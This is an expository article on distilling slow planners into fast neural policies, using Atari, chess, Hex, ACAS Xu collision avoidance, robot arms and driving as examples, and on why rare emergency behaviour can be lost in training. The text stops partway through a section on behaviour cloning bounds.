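# Distilling slow planners into fast policies, and what happens to rare high-stakes behaviour

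## Slow planners, fast policies and the arithmetic of rare events

Policy distillation is a way of building machines that must act quickly. Many programs that control a machine or play a game are planners. Before each action, a planner searches, simulates or optimises over possible futures, then takes the first step of the best one it found. A policy is a simpler rule that maps a situation (a state) to an action. A fast policy, now usually a neural network, does this in one quick computation. Engineers who have a good planner that is too slow for the job can run it in advance, record its trajectories (sequences of states and the actions taken in them), and train a network on them until it picks the same actions. Distillation is the general name for training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, is supervised learning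 on a fixed set of the teacher's own trajectories.

A student can match its planner nearly everywhere and still fail in rare, high-stakes states, such as an emergency stop on a clear road, where a wrong action has severe consequences. Good everyday performance is poor evidence of how the student will act in these states, and the usual training objective gives them almost no weight.

### Why the planner stays behind

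Computation time is the most common obstacle. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) measured it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm, which the controller has to swing up and balance. Their planner used model predictive control, which computes the best sequence of motor commands over a short horizon (here 60 steps of 0.03 seconds), applies the first command, and solves the problem again from the new state. Each solution took 114 milliseconds on average and 733 at worst. A controller that misses its deadline has no new command to send, so the planner had to allow for the worst case and could run reliably only 1.36 times a second. The neural network that copied it stayed just under a millisecond on a graphics processor. Power tools can require even faster control. In *Learning-based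 Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the exact planner consistently overran a control cycle of one millisecond, while its neural copy kept up.

A teacher can also be too large to deploy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes teacher models that are "too big to run on vehicles for real-time decision making", so Waymo distils them into smaller students for the car. Some planners also need something the deployed machine will never have, such as a perfect simulator of its surroundings.

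### A first case: tree search and Atari games

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, used a planner that was slow and needed a simulator. They worked with seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. Their planner was UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by simulating many futures that begin with it.

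To choose one joystick action, UCT simulates possible futures from the game's current state in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. At each step of a simulation, it scores every available action by adding a bonus to the average reward that followed that action in earlier simulations. The bonus is √(log n(s,d) / n(s,a,d)), where n(s,d) is the number of earlier visits to state s at depth d and n(s,a,d) is the number of those visits that continued with action a, so it is large for actions UCT has seldom tried. UCT follows the action with the highest score. When the simulations are over, it drops the bonus and takes the action with the best average reward from the current state.

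For most of the games, Guo and colleagues had the planner, UCT, simulate 10,000 futures of up to 300 steps each, or up to three million steps per decision. This took seconds, whereas real-time play allows about 67 milliseconds, because the games run at 60 frames a second and the players chose an action every fourth frame in all titles but one. The researchers therefore ran UCT offline, and recording 800 complete games of a single title took a few days on a multicore computer. For every state in those recordings, they stored the last four screen frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the action UCT chose. They then trained an image-processing network with three hidden layers to predict the action from the frames. The network needed about a ten-thousandth of a second per decision. Another version, which learned UCT's estimated value for every action instead of its choice, scored less than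 half as much in Beam Rider and Seaquest, though slightly more in Q*bert.

Guo and colleagues worried that a student trained only on the planner's games would stray into states that the planner never visited. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the training data include the states the student will meet in use. So they built an interleaved variant. UCT played the first 200 games and the network trained on them. The network then played the next 200 games, with 5% random actions, and UCT labelled each state the network reached with the action it would have taken there. The researchers added these labels to the data, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle until they had 800 games. This is on-policy distillation, in which the student acts and the teacher labels or scores the states the student reaches. The variant is a special case of an earlier algorithm called DAgger.

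The table gives average scores for players that took 5% of their actions at random. DQN (deep Q-network), the best real-time player before this work, learned by trial and error, without a planner.

| Game | Planner (UCT) | Student, planner's games only | Student, interleaved | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 | 168 |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 | 470 |
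| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 | 581 |

Distillation beat trial and error in six games out of seven. In the NIPS review record for *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, a reviewer doubted that the comparison was fair because the distilled players needed full access to the simulator. The researchers replied that the players needed it only during training. The student also scored well below the planner in some games, with the plain version keeping about 90% of the planner's score in Pong but 29% in Space Invaders. Interleaving helped in four games and made no real difference in the other three. It also made better use of extra data. In Enduro, doubling the data from 800 to 1,600 games raised the plain student's score from 558 to 581 and the interleaved student's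 from 601 to 670.

Scores like these come from closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what it meets next, as they do in real use. That makes them more informative than a count of matching actions on recorded states. But they are averages over whole games, and Guo and colleagues did not score the decisive moments separately. A side result gives a hint of how much those moments matter. When the researchers removed the 5% of random actions, the plain student's score rose from 11,574 to 19,890 in Q*bert, but only from 672 to 680 in Space Invaders. Guo and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that a single wrong action can be terminal in some games.

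A student also inherits its teacher's limitations, and no method of preserving the planner's behaviour can correct them. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface. Collecting six takes longer than the 300 steps that UCT simulated, so neither UCT nor the networks that copied it deliberately went after divers.

### What the student minimises

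Behaviour cloning has a short mathematical statement. Let s₁, …, s_N be the recorded states. Training looks for the policy π that minimises

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(s_i, \pi)$$

where the loss ℓ measures how far π disagrees with the planner in one state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the same objective as an expected loss over the states that the expert encounters. The simplest choice of ℓ is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the student picks a different action and 0 if it picks the same one. Neural networks usually train on a smoother relative, −log P(a*|s), where P(a*|s) is the probability that the student gives to the planner's action a*.

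*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used that second loss as one of three training targets in a far larger project on chess. The teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16, estimated the value of every legal move in positions from 10 million games. This produced 15.3 billion values, equivalent to about 8,864 days of search on one processor. The strongest student, a network of 270 million parameters, learned to predict those values and played at grandmaster level against people online without any search. It solved 95.4% of a set of hard puzzles, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the labels, solved 99.8%. Those success rates look close because both solved most of the puzzles, but the student failed 4.6% and Stockfish 0.2%, so the student missed about 23 times as many of the positions that require an exact line of play.

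### One million states, one hundred emergencies

The formula for L(π) gives every recorded state the same weight, 1/N, however serious a mistake in that state would be. Suppose a driving planner has 1,000,000 recorded states, of which 100 call for emergency braking. Student A copies the planner perfectly except that it never brakes in an emergency. It disagrees with the planner in 100 states, so its agreement is 99.99% and its average 0–1 loss is 0.0001. Student B brakes correctly in all 100 emergencies but makes a small steering error in 1,000 ordinary states. Its agreement is 99.9% and its loss is 0.001, ten times Student A's, so the training objective ranks Student A higher even though it never brakes in an emergency.

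Expected harm ranks them the other way. It multiplies how often each state occurs by the cost of the student's action there, and adds up the products:

$$H(\pi) = \sum_{s} d(s)\, C(s, \pi(s))$$

Here d(s) is the frequency of state s and C is the cost. The European Commission's page for *Article 3* of the EU AI Act likewise defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose that a steering slip does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency stop does 10,000. Student A then does 1,000,000 units of harm over the recorded states, and Student B does 1,000. Student B does less harm whenever a missed stop is more than ten times as bad as a slip. Ross and colleagues write C for the true cost of the task and ℓ for the "surrogate" that the learner minimises instead, because the designer often does not know C.

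The smoother loss reduces the problem a little. A student that gave the brake a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every state would incur a loss of about 9.2 in each emergency, compared with 1 under the 0–1 loss. But its average loss over the million states would still be only about 0.001, and it would never brake, because it takes the most probable action. Training in batches weakens the signal further. With batches of 4,096 states, the size Ruoss and colleagues used, about two in three would contain no emergency.

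The student may still learn to brake, because a policy that agrees with the planner in every state has zero loss. But the arithmetic shows that the training pressure towards braking is weak, so anything else that competes for the network's capacity or training time can outweigh it.

Real driving data show the same pattern, though less extreme. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate logged driving and found hard braking in about 1.5% of the frames. They argue that under-braking doesn't show up in the aggregate error, and their baseline model's results support this. Away from traffic lights and stop lines, its predicted path over five seconds was off by 0.69 metres on average, but by 1.06 metres in frames where the driver was about to slow down. Emergency stops are a small part of hard braking, so errors in them show up even less in the average.

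Rarity makes the training signal noisy as well as small. A network estimates from a sample of data which way to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse an idealised case in which ordinary states add only noise that averages to zero, and all the information comes from rare states, which make up a fraction ρ of the total. If individual gradients are about equally large in both groups, an estimate from all states has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one from the rare states alone. That factor is 10,000 in the braking example. It is a million if ρ is one in a million, which Liu and Feng give as typical for driving. Their assumption fits best at the start of training. Once the student has learned to handle ordinary states, they produce smaller gradients and less noise, so the factor should shrink.

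Liu and Feng also warn that crashes are not the only informative rare states. A near miss, a recorded episode that almost ended in catastrophe, contains the action that prevented it, and a learner needs records of both crashes and near misses. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes both as exceedingly sparse in driving logs.

### Never learned, or learned and lost

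A student that does not brake in an emergency may never have learned to, because emergencies were under-represented in its data and the weak pressure described above was not enough to teach it. Or it may have learned and then lost the skill when it was trained on other data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that when a network trains on task A and then on task B, the later training changes the weights that mattered for A to suit B. A driving student might learn emergency stops in simulation and lose them during months of updates on uneventful city traffic.

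A student that never learned to brake in emergencies and one that learned but later forgot fail in the same way, but they need different fixes. Adding more emergencies to the data, or weighting them more heavily, would help the student that never learned. The student that forgot needs its braking behaviour protected during later training, which a larger first dataset will not do. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by saving copies of the network during training and testing each one on the 100 braking states. Accuracy that stays at zero suggests that emergencies were under-represented, while accuracy that rises and then falls suggests forgetting.

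Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, kept such a record for every training example. They counted a forgetting event whenever a network misclassified an image that it had previously classified correctly, and they treated images it never got right as a separate group. The main experiments used one shuffled dataset and no second task, yet only 31% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, were learned and never forgotten across all five training runs. The most frequently forgotten images had wrong labels or uncommon features. Unusual examples are thus exposed to both dangers, which blurs the distinction in practice, because a network can forget a rare state between one appearance in the training data and the next.

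Training a model on a new task can drastically reduce its performance on earlier ones. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and trained it to control a robot, using only robot data. Its score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Blind guessing would get about half of the questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise objects. Such forgetting is not inevitable. *Simple Recipe Works*, another 2026 study of robot models, found little forgetting when large pre-trained models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning.

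Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show that a language model can fail to recall facts it still stores. They taught a model two sets of invented biographies and then trained it on new ones that resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and only later declined for good. The early part of the new training had shifted all the old memories in a common direction, which made them inaccessible without erasing them. A driving policy that stores how to brake but can't use that knowledge will still hit the obstacle, but restoring the skill may take far less training than if it had been erased.

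### Four views

Engineers disagree about how to preserve rare behaviour through distillation. Some think that enough planner data and a suitable loss will preserve what matters. Others think the planner must label the states its student reaches, because a careful planner's own trajectories seldom include the trouble the student will get into. A third group would make rare, high-stakes states count for more in training. They use methods such as prioritised replay, which stores past experience and trains more often on examples with higher priority scores, and importance weights, which correct for sampling some examples more or less often than they naturally occur. A fourth group would not trust the fast policy with these cases at all, and would have a separate safeguard handle them.

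## The view that enough planner data and a suitable loss preserve what matters

Some engineers regard distillation as compression. They see a planner's decisions as a function from states to actions, which a large enough neural network can copy. If the network chooses wrong actions in rare states, they attribute the errors to too few examples of those states or an unsuitable loss, both of which they think standard methods can fix. The best evidence for this view comes from aircraft collision avoidance, where a wrong action can be fatal and a single table can hold the planner's action for every situation.

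### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect possible mid-air collisions and advise the pilot or autopilot how to avoid them. Earlier systems followed hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how engineers replaced those rules with dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem by working backwards from the last step.

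The engineers divide all possible encounters into a grid of discrete states. They assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision and small costs to issuing or reversing an advisory. The calculation starts at the moment of potential collision and moves back one time step. For each state there, it considers every advisory, uses a probabilistic model of the two aircraft to predict which states could follow, and averages their values. Written as a score, where higher is better, the result for advisory a in state s is

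$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where c is the immediate cost, P(s'|s,a) is the probability that state s' comes next, and the maximum picks the best advisory in that next state. Repeating this step back through time fills the table.

In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score. The slow planning happens before take-off, so the obstacle is memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked on the turn advisories of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. There are five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Seven variables describe a state, including the intruder's distance and heading, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advisory. The full table took up hundreds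 of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. The smaller table still took up more than 2 GB, and a version for older certified aircraft computers needed to stay under about 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers to take the seven variables and output the five scores. Its roughly 600,000 parameters occupy 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days and 1,200 passes through the table. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative the researchers tried, gave a different advisory in more than 6% of states even at 100 MB.

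### A loss that protects the order of the scores

The usual loss for predicting numbers is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. A network trained with it can still reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at 10.0 and a weak left turn at 9.8. A network that predicts 9.8 and 10.0 picks the wrong turn, while one that predicts 10.2 and 9.6 picks the right one. Both networks are off by 0.2 on each score, so their mean squared error is the same. In many ACAS Xu states the two best advisories had close scores, so small numerical errors could produce a very different policy.

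Training the network to name only the best advisory would avoid the problem, but the system needs the scores. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. It also combines scores when more than one intruder is nearby.

Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared errors and made some of them more expensive. Their asymmetric loss for one state has the form

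$$\ell(s) = \sum_{a} w_a \left(\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

where Q̂ is the network's prediction. The weight w is 4k if a is the best advisory and the prediction is too low, k if a is any other advisory and the prediction is too high, and 1 otherwise, with k greater than 1. The factor of four compensates for there being four other advisories for every best one. If k is 10, the network that swapped the two turns has a loss of 2.0 and the one that kept their order has a loss of 0.08. Training now pushes the best score up and the others down, so the small errors that remain tend to leave the choice unchanged.

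With the new asymmetric loss, the network kept the table's turn advisories in 90–94% of the states where the aircraft had to turn, compared with 72–74% with plain mean squared error.

### Simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests of the table and the networks in millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise.

| System | Encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed advisory | Computing time relative to table |
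|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 0.74% | 1 |
| One large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 0.69% | 50 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 | 2.70% | 1 |
| 45 small networks, first version | 10 million | 1.846 | 4.75% | 0.97 |
| 45 small networks, penalty removed from training data | 10 million | 1.564 | 4.35% | 0.97 |
| 45 small networks, also trained with online costs | 10 million | 1.451 | 3.14% | 0.97 |

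The large network had fewer near collisions than the table it copied, but it took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. That was too slow for an old computer that might have to track 30 intruders and evaluate the network hundreds of times a second. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and only one runs for any given state. The engineers had also updated the table to reduce the number of alerts that stop and start again, so the later networks copied the updated table instead of the original.

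The first set of small networks was faster than the table but had 25% more near mid-air collisions. Julian and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the training data. One was an extra penalty for declaring an encounter clear too early, which applied when the aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty created a sharp edge in the scores. A small network represents a smooth function, so it fitted the edge badly and made errors elsewhere. A short formula gives the penalty, so the researchers took it out of the training data and added it back to the network's output. The rate of near mid-air collisions fell from 1.846 to 1.564 per 10,000.

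The other problem came from the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the table's scores in flight with "online costs", which let designers tune its behaviour. One of them lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system does not end a strong alert too soon. Suppose the table scores "clear" at 10 and a strong left turn at 9. An online cost of 2 lowers "clear" to 8, and the turn continues. But the asymmetric loss tends to widen the gap between the best score and the rest. If the network's scores are 10.8 and 8.3, the same cost leaves "clear" ahead at 8.8, and the alert ends. The researchers retrained the networks, defining the best advisory as the one with the highest score after the online costs are applied. This lowered the rate to 1.451, slightly below the table's 1.472, though the networks still reversed their advisories more often.

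A student can beat its teacher here because the table holds scores only at grid points. Between them, the system uses the nearest point, so its advisories change in jumps. The network is a continuous function and interpolates more smoothly. In one simulated encounter, it issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision. But if every encounter counted equally, the final networks would have had about 1,451 near collisions and the table 1,472. That difference could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the networks matched the table.

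This result strongly supports the view that data and loss are enough. Both repairs changed only what the network had to learn, and the excess of near collisions disappeared.

### Robot arms in unfamiliar scenes

Most planners face too many situations for their decisions to be listed in a table. The scenes a robot arm meets among household objects, for example, are too varied to cover completely, so its student has to generalise from a sample. In *Neural MP*, Dalal, Khaky and colleagues (2024) generated a million simulated scenes from shelves, cabinets, microwaves and models of everyday objects. In each scene, the planner AIT* searched for a collision-free path by sampling possible arm positions and linking them into a tree.

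The raw plans made poor training data because their waypoints were far apart, so Dalal and colleagues smoothed them into small steps. AIT* can also return a different route each time it plans for the same scene, and a network trained on squared error would tend towards the average of those routes, which may run through an obstacle. The researchers therefore had their network predict a mixture of probability distributions, which can represent separate routes. In simulation, this beat squared error by 7%.

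They then tested the student on 48 real tasks, in scenes outside its training data. It succeeded in 67% of them after one second of computation. AIT* succeeded in 73% with 80 seconds to plan and 46% with ten. With a simple check added, the student succeeded in 96%, taking three seconds. The check samples 100 paths from the network and selects the one along which the arm overlaps least with the observed obstacles.

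That check is a small planner, so the 96% is not evidence that the network alone preserved the ability to avoid collisions. The difference was larger when the arm was holding an object. Success was 81% with the check and 31% without it, partly because some objects were unlike those in training.

The student's success rate on simulated shelves and bins it had not seen rose steadily with more data, from 15% with 1,000 training trajectories to 50% with 10,000, 65% with 100,000 and 80% with a million. The last tenfold increase cut failures from 35% to 20%. If each further tenfold increase cut failures by the same proportion, it would take about five more, or 100 billion trajectories in total, to reach a failure rate of about 1%, which may still be too high where a failure is disastrous.

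### Chess without search

The student that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish had far more data and performed correspondingly better. It reached an Elo rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training labels, reached 2,713. A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score about ten points for every one its opponent scores, so the student would be expected to take less than a tenth of the points in a match against its teacher.

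Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the student's ratings against people and against programs. People resign lost positions that programs play on, the two groups of opponents may have inconsistent ratings, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder could explain most of the losses to programs, which is evidence for the third explanation.

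Two other weaknesses came from missing information, so more games with the same inputs and labels would not have fixed them. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student receives only the current board and cannot detect a coming repetition. The training labels also gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, so the student could not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To address this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the student rated its five best moves above 99%.

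The training target also mattered. A small version of the student solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles after learning the value of every legal move, but 65.7% after learning only Stockfish's chosen move. Much of that difference came from the larger number of examples, since each position yields many values but only one best move. With equal numbers of examples, the version trained on values was still about 250 Elo points stronger. Unlike the best move alone, values show how much worse each alternative is.

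Part of the remaining gap may come from the student's design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed for playing strength, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks outperform their own student models of similar size. One of the networks recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down.

### Expert iteration

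In all these cases the planner stays fixed while the student learns, so the planner's mistakes set a limit, as they did with the divers in Seaquest. Expert iteration raises that limit by using the student to improve the planner. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method with the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each round has four steps:

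1. The student plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The planner, a tree search, analyses each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The student trains to predict those preferences.
4. The planner adopts the new student as a guide, and the next round begins.

During the search, the guide adds a bonus to each move's score proportional to π(a|s)/(n(s,a) + 1), where π(a|s) is the probability that the student gives to move a and n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries the student's favoured moves early, and the bonus shrinks as the search gathers its own evidence. In Hex, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. Later students playing without search beat planners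 from earlier in training.

AlphaZero, the program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Its network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v. It trains to minimise

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

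where z is the actual result of the game and π_a is the probability that the search gave to move a. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term is the distillation, since it pulls the student's probabilities towards the planner's. The guidance made the search very selective. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose any of their 100 games.

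AlphaZero still searches when it plays. Ruoss and colleagues tested a later version with and without search. It solved 95.6% of their hard puzzles with 400 simulations per move, but only 56.1% when it picked moves using its move probabilities alone. Expert iteration can therefore produce an excellent planner and a much weaker student, so its success is weaker evidence for dropping the planner than its fame suggests.

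### Whether average measures would reveal a loss

Engineers who rely on data and a good loss usually judge the student by an average, such as the share of states in which it matches the planner. They assume that this average would drop noticeably if the student had lost important behaviour.

The Hex experiments give a reason to doubt this view. Anthony and colleagues trained one student to predict the move the planner chose, and another to predict how the planner had divided its simulations among all the moves. The first failed to predict the planner's move in 47.0% of positions and the second in 47.7%, yet the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the planner divides its simulations between them, so a student trained on that division is penalised little for confusing them. It can sacrifice accuracy there to gain it where one move is clearly best.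 The average error rate counts all mistakes equally, so it does not reflect this improvement.

The ACAS Xu results follow a similar pattern. The large network's advisories differed from the table's in 2% of all states, but even with the asymmetric loss, 6–10% of turn advisories changed. Some of those changes may be harmless swaps between a weak and a strong turn in the same direction. The small networks' advisory maps looked much like the table's, and the extra near collisions and reversals became apparent only in simulated encounters. Because simulations cover only a sample of possible encounters, Julian and colleagues suggest formal proofs about the network as a further check.

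*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used public ACAS Xu networks with lookup tables for the system. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn. Some of this gap may come from a mismatch of versions. These tables hold about 450 million states, nearly four times as many as the one Julian and colleagues compressed, so the networks may have trained on different data. The comparison therefore does not establish that the 2018 networks were this poor, but it does show that the pattern in the braking example also occurs in real networks.

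Boniol and colleagues also found that they could avoid the errors by storing the advisories as binary decision diagrams. These reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests and merge identical branches. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and shrink each table from 944 MB to less than 3 MB. But they omit the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

### Whether the data contain the rare states

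Julian and colleagues had an advantage that most engineers lack, because the table contained an entry for every state on the grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), which compresses simplified versions of these tables, describes the task as "minimally lossy compression of a known, discrete function", with no need to generalise to unseen states. A table also removes the imbalance that made emergency braking so hard to learn. Each grid state appears once, so a state just before a collision counts as much in training as one with no aircraft nearby, however rarely the near-collision occurs in flight.

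The robot and chess projects had no complete table, but they too departed from natural frequencies. Dalal and colleagues placed half of their sampled arm positions in tight spaces, such as the inside of a microwave, so that the planner would have to demonstrate how to move around obstacles. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate chess positions, which would otherwise have filled the data with common openings. When they restored the natural frequencies for a small version of the student, its success on puzzles fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, a drop they attribute to the data being less diverse. So in practice, "enough data" has meant data that engineers deliberately made more varied than ordinary use would produce.

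Students did worse on cases outside that variety. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the rating of a small version of the chess student fell from 2,054 to 1,539. The robot student struggled with a toy sword twice the size of any object it had held in training.

Self-play does not guarantee coverage either, even when the planner remains in use. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by playing itself. An opponent trained to exploit KataGo won 72% of games, even though KataGo searched with ten million simulations per move and was far stronger than any human player.

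In one case, a student did catch up with its planner. Anthony and colleagues gave their Hex student three more batches of 100,000 positions after its initial training, and it gained 120 Elo points and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. They collected the extra positions by on-policy distillation, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of more positions from the benefit of using positions from the student's own play.

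## The view that the planner must label the states the student reaches

The Hex student became stronger after training on extra positions from its own play. Some engineers think where training positions come from matters more than how many there are, so they favour on-policy distillation.

### How one mistake leads to others

Supervised learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble those it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. Ross and colleagues later showed the effect in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of every action, and it always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A student cloned from its play often got stuck against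 an obstacle, because the planner had never been in that position, and training on more recordings of the planner did not help.

A short argument shows how much such mistakes can cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and both planner and student always choose the same action in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the student disagrees with the planner at step t while the planner is in control, and let ε be the average of these probabilities over all T steps. Until its first disagreement, the student visits exactly the states the planner would have visited. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that the training data offer no guidance, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 in each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. If J is the expected total cost, π the student and π* the planner, then

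$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

In a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, T is 600. If the student agrees with the planner 99.99% of the time and is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, it has about a 6% chance of making one, which spoils 300 steps on average. The expected number of spoiled steps is about 18, compared with 0.06 if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound is 36 because it also covers the case in which mistakes cluster at the start. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound. Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show this quadratic growth, although growth is slower in many systems.

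The argument also implies that states that are rare in the expert's data can be common when the student acts. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based driving model trained on a fixed set of expert drives. Its training data contained very few moments when a collision was imminent. Such moments were frequent when SimLingo drove in simulation, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

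### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which is the general form of the interleaved training that Guo and colleagues used on Atari games. It works as follows:

1. The planner acts, and the student trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The student acts, and the engineers record the states it reaches.
3. The planner computes the action it would have taken in each of those states.
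4. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain the student on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the engineers keep the student that performs best on validation data.

In step 2, the planner can also choose some of the actions, with its share shrinking each round. In Mario, halving that share each round gave an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, compared with 2,980 when the student took full control from the second round. The planner's occasional actions freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human driver as teacher. The cloned student kept falling off no matter how many of the driver's laps it trained on, but the DAgger student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled frames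 each.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the planner could repair a mistake. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the planner takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine replacing the student with the planner in the last step of the task, then in the last two, and so on back to the start. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the student's probability of error at that step. Adding up the T changes gives

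$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate in the states the student itself reaches. If u is 5 in the driving example, the bound falls from 36 to 0.3.

The growth is linear in T only under several conditions. u must not grow with T. Some policy that the student can represent must agree closely with the planner on the pooled states, or ε will stay large. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data achieves this when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a deep network's loss is not. The planner's share of the actions must shrink towards zero. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, or to (uT)² in the version of the proof that allows for limited data. That would mean thousands of rounds in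 the driving example, whereas Ross and colleagues needed no more than 20 in their games.

The condition on u is the weak point for rare, high-stakes states. If a student fails to brake in an emergency, a planner that takes over a moment later may be unable to prevent the crash. Because u is a maximum over all the states the student reaches, one such state is enough to raise it for the whole task, and if u is close to T, the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger's training loss also gives a fatal mistake the same weight as a harmless one, which a later variant, VIPER, addresses.

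### When behaviour cloning escapes the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the case against cloning rests partly on the wrong loss. They replace the 0–1 loss with the smoother −log P(a*|s), known as the log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned student's expected reward then falls short of the planner's by no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

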